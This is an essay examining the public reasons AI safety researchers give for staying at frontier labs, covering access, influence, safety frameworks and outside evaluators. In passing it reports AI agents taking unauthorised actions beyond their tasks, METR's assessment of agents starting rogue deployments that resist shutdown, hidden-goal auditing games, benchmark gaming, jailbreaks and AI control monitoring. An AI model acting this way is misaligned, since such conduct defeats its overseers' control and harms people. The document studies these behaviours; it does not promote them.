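# Why Safety Researchers Say They Stay at Frontier AI Labs, and How Their Reasons Have Held Up

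## What counts as a public reason for staying, and how to test one

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ researchers whose job is to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some of them think the technology their employers are building could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A few have resigned over this concern. Others have stayed, and several have explained why in posts, interviews and talks.

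Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a clear case. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI, and Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger kept his job, though he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one.

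The number is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

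Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is real and that nobody has a plan, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, traces the split to the argument that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon decided that this was not a good enough reason to keep working there, while Hubinger, on Stanciuc's reading, decided that it was. Whatever Hubinger's actual reasoning, a belief about the size of the risk does not settle whether to keep the job without a further argument.

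A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, here mainly the three named above. A safety researcher is an employee whose main job is to reduce the harm AI systems could do. Capabilities work increases what AI systems can do. The standard example is research on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Coxon, whose resignation was the most widely read of 2026, worked on pretraining and so was not a safety researcher. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

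Safety work and capabilities work overlap in their effects, so the line between them depends on aim. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what goes on inside models, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that safety work with no effect on capabilities is probably bad safety work. A model that does what people want is also a better product. Nanda asks whether a project advances safety more than it advances capability in general. That seems a sensible test, but a sincere safety researcher whose work passes it may still speed up the technology that worries them, and any honest case for staying has to count that as a downside.

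### Reasons, excuses and motives

A public reason for staying is one that a named employee gives openly. People often confuse it with three other things.

A reason for joining differs from a reason for staying, because someone about to join has not yet seen the company from inside. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, was open about this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thought the job might be the best way to help and took it partly to find out. Someone who has been there for three years should know the answer, and can fairly be expected to say what they found.

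Researchers' reasons for joining a lab often become their reasons for staying. Hubinger explained in early 2023 why he was joining Anthropic, and his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, still pointed readers to that explanation in 2025, so it is fair to read it as a reason for staying too. But he wrote the explanation before Anthropic had released any model to the public, and the company had filed to sell shares by the summer of 2026, so the explanation's premises need checking again.

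Someone who offers an excuse for staying concedes the harm and asks for less blame, while someone who offers a reason argues that staying is the better course. The same statement can be either. Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". A researcher who says this and means only that their own work makes no difference to the harm is offering an excuse. It becomes a reason if they also say what their presence improves.

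Company leaders defend themselves with the race argument, which holds that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will build the same systems anyway. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the labs, calls this their "excuse" in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), though he is not confident that building the technology on such grounds is wrong. He argues more firmly that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also make every effort to change the circumstances. This gives a rough way to tell a reason from an excuse. A person whose real reason is the race should want it to end and should be doing something about it.

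Private motives for staying include salary, shares, friends at work and the pleasure of being where things happen. The sums are large. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. Coxon quit two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (become his to keep), and told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from talking up its valuation.

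That removes one suspicion about Coxon's warning, but the warning could still be false, just as a colleague's reason for staying could still be true even though the colleague draws a salary. Outsiders can't read a speaker's motives, but a possible motive is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight and rely more on evidence that others can check. Hubinger concedes this in a comment, calling Anthropic "very good" and then adding "but I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will".

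### When researchers have explained themselves

Public statements about staying or going have come in bursts.

- May 2024: several people left OpenAI over safety. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that Fortune (2026) later compared with Coxon's, and then moved to Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) described as basically the same job.
- July to December 2025: the long interviews and posts. Nanda recorded his conversations for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, in July. Carlsmith published on 3 November. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, sat down with Wiblin on 4 December.
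- August to October 2026: the resignations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and gave the reasons in Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Coxon quit on 8 September. By 3 October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit too, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported.

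Some statements from that autumn don't fit the usual categories. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the day after Coxon left. His reason, given in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, is that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". This is an overseer's reason for joining, not an employee's reason for staying. OpenAI also dismissed three safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, does not explain a choice to leave. It defends the kind of work they had been doing at the company.

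The arguments of 2025 are the most developed, and they can be tested against later events because they came before the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real targets. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote under very different conditions in September 2026, within days of a resignation post that drew more than 100 million views. In the passages quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they are blunter about the danger and say much less about why a person should stay.

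### Five reasons and the argument they share

Most of what researchers have said comes down to five reasons.

| Reason | What the researcher claims | Who gave it | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Safety research goes better with the models, tests and colleagues that only a lab has | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, to 80,000 Hours | While employed, 2025 |
| Influence | Someone inside can affect what the company launches and which safeguards it uses | Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind, to Wiblin | While employed, 2025 |
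| Replacement | If the researcher left, someone less careful would do the work, or nobody would | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, to Wiblin | While employed, 2025 |
| A careful company at the front | The world is safer with this company among the leaders, so helping it helps everyone | Joe Carlsmith, Anthropic, in Carlsmith | On joining, 2025 |
| Warning from inside | The public and governments learn of dangers sooner from people who work there | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, quoted by Axios | By example, 2026 |

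The fit is looser in some rows than in others. Shah argued that the hard part of safety is getting known measures implemented amid a company's competing demands. That this requires people inside is an inference. Nanda covers only half of the replacement reason. He said that without a safety team some useful measures would take a very long time or "won't happen at all", but he did not mention a reckless successor. Hubinger warned the public but did not present doing so as his reason for staying. Korbak and colleagues came closest to stating the premise when they wrote, after their dismissal, that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

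Behind all five lies one argument. Written out, it has four premises.

1. The job lets this person do something that reduces the danger from AI.
2. The good it does outweighs the harm the person adds by being there, for instance by helping the company move faster or look more responsible than it is.
3. What is left over is more than the person could achieve by leaving for the best alternative, counting whatever a successor would do in the old post.
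4. Staying is not wrong in itself, whatever good comes of it.

If all four hold, the person should stay.

A little notation shows where each reason does its work. Let J be the good that a person does in the lab job, minus the harm. Let R be the same quantity for whoever would fill the post, or zero if it stayed empty. Let A be the good that the person would add in the best job elsewhere. The counterfactual effect of staying, meaning the difference between what happens if the person stays and what would happen if that person left, is then

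J − (R + A)

and staying does more good when this is above zero. Replaceability is how close R comes to J. For someone easy to replace the two nearly cancel, and even a modest job elsewhere wins.

Researchers who cite access or influence are claiming that J is large. Those who cite replacement are claiming that R is small, or negative if a careless successor would do damage. Someone who trusts the company to lead responsibly counts its success as a benefit in J, while a critic would count it as a cost. If officials and journalists listen more closely to current staff, warning from inside raises J, and A is lower because the same person would carry less weight after leaving. Researchers usually offer several of these reasons together, which is reasonable, but it lets them switch to another reason whenever one becomes hard to defend.

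Comparing the good and harm that staying would do cannot show that staying isn't wrong in itself. A person may think it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if refusing would save nobody. Carlsmith treats these as separate questions, and holds that some people could be right to do safety work even at a company that does more harm than good overall.

### How to test a reason

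Christiano asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The same standard suits the reasons their employees give for staying, and it leads to four questions.

One test of a reason is whether its factual premise was true, which is often the easiest thing to check. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team is much better placed than any outsider to get a safety technique into Gemini, Google's main model, because the team can work on the model directly and knows which internal evaluations other teams care about, some of which are not public. These claims about what insiders can see and do could be false, or become false if a company changes its rules.

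One way to test a reason for staying is to check whether the predicted benefit appeared. The prediction must have been made before the event and be specific enough to turn out right or wrong, such as "We expect to have a working monitor in place before models reach this level." A general hope of making things go better is too vague to test.

The evidence that staying caused an outcome is nearly always thin. Wiblin raised this problem with Nanda, saying that if safety work makes a model easier to sell, the company will presumably pay for it whoever is on the staff. Nanda answered that a company which waits for commercial pressure fixes problems late and in a hurry, usually by adding training data aimed at the fault, and that he would not expect this to work for something like deception. This is a smaller claim, that the safety team contributes by preparing techniques early, and an outsider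 can at least ask whether a technique was ready before the company needed it.

One way to test a reason for staying is to ask whether any event could have counted against it. Carlsmith said on joining that losing the freedom to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. That could happen, and others can hold Carlsmith to it. "It would be worse without us" has no such condition, because the speaker can take credit if the company behaves well and claim to be needed even more if it behaves badly.

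Much of the evidence needed to test these reasons is confidential, so a reason will often remain unproved, which doesn't mean it is false. A reason can also turn out to be wrong even though it was sensible when the person gave it.

An invented case shows how to apply the questions. Ines tests models at a frontier lab for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In January she writes that she stays because she can delay a launch when a model fails her test, and that she will leave if the company ever launches one that has failed. Her premise is half true, because she sees each model before launch but a vice-president can overrule her. The benefit she described appears in May, when a model fails, the company delays the launch by two weeks and engineers fix the fault.

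It is harder to tell whether Ines caused it. The company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release, already required a test of this type, and a colleague could have run it. But if the standard questions missed the fault and a set Ines wrote herself caught it, she made a difference in May. To judge the whole year, suppose she catches ten serious faults, a successor would catch eight, and at an outside evaluator she would catch three that nobody else would. Ignoring any harm she does, the effect of staying is 10 − (8 + 3), or minus one, and she should go. If the successor would catch only four, the effect is plus three, and she should stay. The answer depends on how good the successor would be, which nobody observes.

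In October a model fails, the vice-president overrules Ines, and the company launches it. This is the event she named in January. If she resigns, her reason was real all along, and what happened in May still counts in its favour. If she stays and writes that the launch would have gone worse without her, she has given a new reason, which has no track record yet.

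## Access to unreleased models, computing power and colleagues

In January 2023 Evan Hubinger left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI risk, to join Anthropic. His most basic reason was that things were heating up and he thought it would be valuable to be "closer to the action". He planned to continue his theoretical work alongside experiments, and expected that being near current models would improve both. By early 2025 he was Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing.

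He had recently worked on a paper with Anthropic while employed elsewhere, and he did not claim that outsiders were shut out. He granted that Anthropic's work on more capable models did harm by increasing competition between labs. He called the company's strategy reasonable but was "quite uncertain" about it.

Safety staff at the other two companies have made related claims. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to research how to control AI much smarter than people. Neel Nanda's point about getting safety techniques into Gemini is another example. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, argued in July 2025 that a frontier company can gather crucial data about what advanced AI can do.

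Written out, the argument has three premises.

1. Important safety research needs models, training data, computing power or staff that only a frontier lab has.
2. People outside the labs cannot get enough of these.
3. The lab uses what its researchers find.

By this argument, a lab that gives outside researchers access raises A, the good a person could do elsewhere, and so weakens this reason for working there.

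### What a lab gives its own staff

Staff can study a model for as long as it exists, including during training. Outside testers usually get a few weeks before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the dates for several OpenAI models. METR, the evaluation nonprofit that Joe Benton later joined, received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These testers were asking different questions, so the shorter periods aren't proof that access is shrinking.

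Insiders can also change a model. For example, they can train one to be deceptive and check whether a test catches it.

Lab researchers can also investigate odd behavior because they have the model and detailed records of what it did. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and found that the model was just really confused.

Safety researchers at a lab can also work with its engineers. Nanda points out that any monitor has to be cheap, because an expensive one could double what Google spends on running Gemini. A researcher who works alongside the people responsible for that budget will probably learn early which ideas have no chance of being used.

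### Results from inside and outside

How much of this a project needs varies a great deal, and Nanda's own examples show the range.

A probe is a simple tool for reading what a model is representing. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then fit a basic statistical rule, such as a linear regression, to tell the two apart. Applying the rule to a new prompt takes very little computation.

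Nanda and his colleagues tested probes on harmful requests that came with a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The probes detected about 99.9 percent of these requests, even though the researchers had not used those jailbreaks to fit them. The jailbreaks had stopped the model from refusing, but its activations still contained a sign that the request was harmful, which the probes could detect. Nanda warned that the number would impress people more than it should, since attackers had not yet had much opportunity to try to beat probes.

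Customers who use a closed model over the internet can't see its activations, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, can. So researchers outside the labs could have run this kind of experiment. Follow-up work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic showed that probes also work on frontier models, even for requests for help with serious bioweapons or cybercrime. That work required access to a frontier model's activations.

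Samuel Marks's auditing game at Anthropic falls somewhere in between. The researchers taught a language model a hidden goal and gave the model to several teams, who competed to find the goal. Some teams could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into parts a person can try to interpret. Most teams found the goal. One team with the tool won so easily that its only member in New York finished before its Pacific coast members started work. The design doesn't seem to require an unreleased model, since an outside group could train a hidden goal into an open-weight one. Anthropic's advantage was probably that it could pay for the training and had enough skilled people to fill the teams.

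Open-weight models are also catching up. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If other skills follow the same pattern, outsiders can study the internals of a model roughly half a year behind the best public ones. That should be good enough for developing a new method, though they can't use it to find out what an unreleased model will do.

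Outsiders need permission to study unreleased models, and in 2026 they got a good deal of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

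Some of the evidence could not have come from testing the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies supplied information about how their models were built and stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' written reasoning to look legible. A METR researcher also spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the company's monitoring of its agents, and found new weaknesses.

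In a second project, from August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes 11 weeks of work using about 15 interviews and internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and dropping to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

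Both METR projects needed material that only the labs hold, and METR's researchers did them without becoming lab employees. The projects are evidence that some important safety research depends on lab resources, but also evidence against the claim that outsiders can't get enough of those resources. Access is a much more convincing reason to stay for someone like Cunningham, who checks a safeguard on the newest models, than for someone developing a general method that would work just as well on an open-weight model.

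### The 20 percent promise

Frontier labs have a great deal of computing power, but their managers decide which researchers can use it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team.

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023. Its task was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, in practice means time on the specialised chips, called GPUs, that train and run AI models.

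In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received close to 20 percent. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget rounds, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

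In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, and reassigned the remaining members. Tech Brew, citing a later New Yorker investigation, reports that the team received around 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

The promise could be read in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The team might have been due 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, either every year for four years or in total over the four years. If it was a total, the team might have been due 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 percent in the fourth.

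C was also a fixed amount, while the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, it would have reached 8C by July 2026, and 5 percent of C would have been about 0.6 percent of the total. OpenAI could then have kept a promise that sounded like a fifth of its resources by providing less than a hundredth of them.

A share of 1 or 2 percent in the first year doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are better evidence. OpenAI's decision to disband the team after ten months is stronger still, because the company would have needed a team to use the chips if it intended to catch up in the fourth year.

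Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about this provision and would fix it. But Leike said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but another said it had been there from the start.

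Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. According to Kahn's sources, he had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power. This suggests that the team's access depended more on his influence than on a company commitment.

A more charitable possibility is that the leadership refused the chips because it had stopped believing in that line of research. In reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety with much more emphasis on testing models in development, and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. Whatever the reason, the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

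This is one team at one company, and research that needs little computing power, such as fitting probes, is less vulnerable to budget decisions. Still, anyone who says they stay for the computing power should be able to say roughly how much they asked for last year and how much they got. Outside organisations have far less to spend, but the grants they raise belong to them. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

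### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Outside access also depends on permission, and METR's terms changed from one project to the next, even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report using only the company's internal version of it, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more evidence, under a different agreement.

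| Work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the companies could do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March (METR) | Each company's best internal models, their raw written reasoning, and non-public information | Redact their own non-public information, or leave the exercise silently. They could not veto the final report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, published in October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal report only | Veto or redact. Anthropic did neither |
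| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October (METR) | Internal data, surveys and staff interviews, without unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Redact non-public information. Anthropic did so heavily, and METR was free to say so |

Outside evaluators gained more access over the year. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. If that happens, access will be a much weaker reason to stay at a lab, at least for people who could get a job at METR.

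AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The labs' goodwill may not be enough to give AISI early access to their models. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote, though a senior US official defended it as standing policy for new frontier models. METR, an American nonprofit, did test Opus 5.5 before its release.

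In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most evaluation work around the start of October.

The institute still produced important findings. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to show that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

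Labs have fair reason to be careful about who gets access. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

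### Who can publish

Critics of staying at a lab for its access say that researchers there may learn a lot but be allowed to share very little of it. Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

In the study of research speed, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable aim if one fears a race, but the redactions mean nobody outside can check the conclusions properly. Anthropic's own researchers can presumably see much of the missing evidence, but they can't publish it either.

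In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that a lack of transparency is a serious problem for the whole field. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and when a company reports good results on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training taught the model to game the test. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If so, research that stays within a lab and a few trusted evaluators does less good than the people doing it may believe.

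Outside evaluators also work under secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved can discuss a non-public model, and only by codename. But METR can still disagree with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence.

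Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An employee might well think the same, but would find it much harder to publish that view under the company's name.

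METR is open about the limits of its independence. It needs good relations with the companies, so it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the spring pilot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A company unhappy with the findings could also have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

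### Whether the lab uses the research

Access does little good if the lab ignores what its researchers find, and there is less public evidence about whether labs use those findings. Wide use of probes was still a hope when Nanda spoke about them in 2025. He said they took little enough computing power to run every time a model is used, and wondered how they would hold up "if people actually start using it in production".

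By early 2026 the companies had working monitors. METR found that they had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although their quality varied. Outsiders can't tell which monitors came from the labs' own safety research and which came from ordinary security engineering. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) to improve safety. Such a slowdown gives safety staff time to apply a method if they have one ready.

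Outsiders can also prompt changes. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and described how OpenAI had followed up on them. But METR could only recommend changes. When an evaluator finds a gap in a lab's monitoring, the lab's own engineers have to close it, and a safety researcher who works beside them can help write the fix and check that it works on the next model.

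## Influence over launches and company policy

A company may release a model even when its safety researchers know what is wrong with it. Researchers who stay for influence believe they can make this less likely, and they have three ways of doing so. They can advise the managers who decide on launches, though the managers can ignore them. They can hold a formal vote or veto, so that a launch requires their agreement. Or they can build safeguards, such as a monitor that detects harmful requests, and get the company to use them.

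Outsiders need different evidence to assess influence through vetoes, safeguards and advice. Anyone can check whether a company's published rules give safety staff a veto. When a safeguard is in use, the software itself is evidence, but the public rarely learns who built it. Advice is the hardest to assess, because an outsider would have to know what the adviser recommended and what the managers would have done otherwise.

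Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, both at Google DeepMind, have described how they try to change what their company does, though neither claims to have a veto.

### Advisers at Google DeepMind

Before Shah's interview with 80,000 Hours, listeners most often asked whether his team could veto the training or launch of a future AGI, an AI system with abilities as general as a person's. Shah's literal answer was that the team advises, and that if Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with its recommendation, Pichai's decision prevails.

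In practice, Shah takes a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she passes it up one more level with a recommendation not to launch. Dragan started as head of safety and now also co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape how a model behaves, so when she objects to a launch, she is also responsible for the product.

Shah disliked the assumption that safety staff and the company are adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He thinks worried outsiders would make better predictions if they treated the company as apathetic. By his account, the company does care, but it can make only a few safety changes at a time because a single model, Gemini, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety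 can unexpectedly damage several of the others.

In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda similarly says that nobody at a large company has the job of looking across the whole organisation for useful things left undone, and that machine learning engineers tend to concentrate on faults they can see today. He therefore thinks some useful measures depend on a safety team even when nobody opposes them. He used to think of a company as something like an efficient market, where somebody was presumably already taking any safety measure that would make money and nobody would allow one that wouldn't. He now considers that view badly wrong.

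This account of influence is believable, partly because it is so modest. But it mostly concerns measures that involve little sacrifice for the company, and it doesn't show how much influence safety staff have when they want to delay a product.

To gain this influence, Nanda recommends becoming a trusted technical adviser whom senior people consult because they don't see the adviser as an ideologue. He wants safety staff to say when a concern is scaremongering, so that managers will listen when something worrying does happen. He names Shah as someone who has made DeepMind safer in this way. Shah is Nanda's manager, so Nanda is well informed about his work but is hardly an independent source.

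Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is more sceptical. As Wiblin summarised her view to Nanda, many technical people join labs hoping to affect high-level decisions, but this takes a talent for building agreement among managers, and researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda saw some truth in this. He said most of the people who improve safety at DeepMind don't try to influence its leaders; a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others produce the results and code those few need.

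An ordinary researcher therefore influences these decisions mostly through people like Shah and Dragan, and that influence depends on whether they stay and keep their standing. OpenAI's Superalignment team similarly depended on Ilya Sutskever.

Being a trusted adviser also makes it hard to judge one's own influence. An adviser who objects only when very sure will seldom lose an argument. That could be because managers respect the advice, or because the adviser has learned which objections not to raise. The adviser may not know which until the company would have to give up something important to follow the advice.

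### Getting safeguards into the product

Shah told Wiblin that his team's main difficulty had changed. The team used to need people who could work out the ideal approach to a problem and write a good paper about it. Over the year or two before December 2025, it increasingly needed people who would get obviously useful measures working inside the company. That work requires more software engineering, though someone still has to design good tests and judge the results.

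According to Nanda, the people who choose what goes into a frontier model ask four things about a safety technique:

- whether it solves a problem they care about
- whether it makes the model worse at anything else
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how much work it takes to build in

Nanda says academic papers often don't check for the side effects of safety measures. A monitor for cybercrime, for example, is useless if it keeps interrupting ordinary customers.

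He illustrates the last point with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic turned up one concept inside a model until the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical turned up instead, would need very little extra computation. But engineers would have to alter the highly tuned code that runs the model, and other teams that use that code would have to check whether the change broke anything for them. A separate program that only reads the model's finished text meets much less resistance.

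Nanda advises starting with something that colleagues already want. If a monitor helps today's product, the company will build the infrastructure for it, and a later version aimed at more serious dangers becomes a small addition. It also helps to bring finished code, since it is easier to get a busy engineer to approve a change than to write one.

Nanda likes safety frameworks because he thinks they create "managed crises", in which a test result prompts the company to act before anything has gone wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off DeepMind's early warning for cyber ability, Nanda said, there was suddenly a lot of interest in preparing safeguards before a model became dangerous. That is evidence that a written threshold can get a company interested in safeguards, though not that it will produce working ones.

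Shah believes company safety teams probably have the most influence over the technical steps taken to make AI systems safe. But when Wiblin asked which outside research had helped DeepMind most, Shah named the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Redwood distinguished between models that developers trust and more capable ones that they don't, and showed how to test ways of using the trusted models to monitor the untrusted ones. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Shah said Redwood's ideas changed how he thinks about monitoring. He expects arguments based on AI control to be the company's main case for Gemini's safety in the medium term, at least against the danger of a misaligned model used internally.

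A person can influence a lab's safeguards without working there, but usually needs someone inside to take up the work. Outsiders also misread companies. Researchers used to publish jailbreaks as proof that labs couldn't defend their models, but Shah says DeepMind hadn't yet tried, because it had judged that its models weren't capable enough for misuse to matter much. Redwood's success strengthens the case for staying for the few insiders who can recognise useful outside work and get it adopted, but weakens it for someone who could be doing that work at Redwood.

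### Who decides on a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows where safety staff fit into a formal decision. It addresses severe harm from three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as harm that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model reaches the High level if it could significantly increase an existing danger of this kind, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before launch, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

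The decision runs as follows.

1. Staff put the model through automated tests, using a version that almost never refuses, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
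3. If the model has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could come about, the measures against each, how well those measures work and how much risk is left.
4. The group recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
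6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

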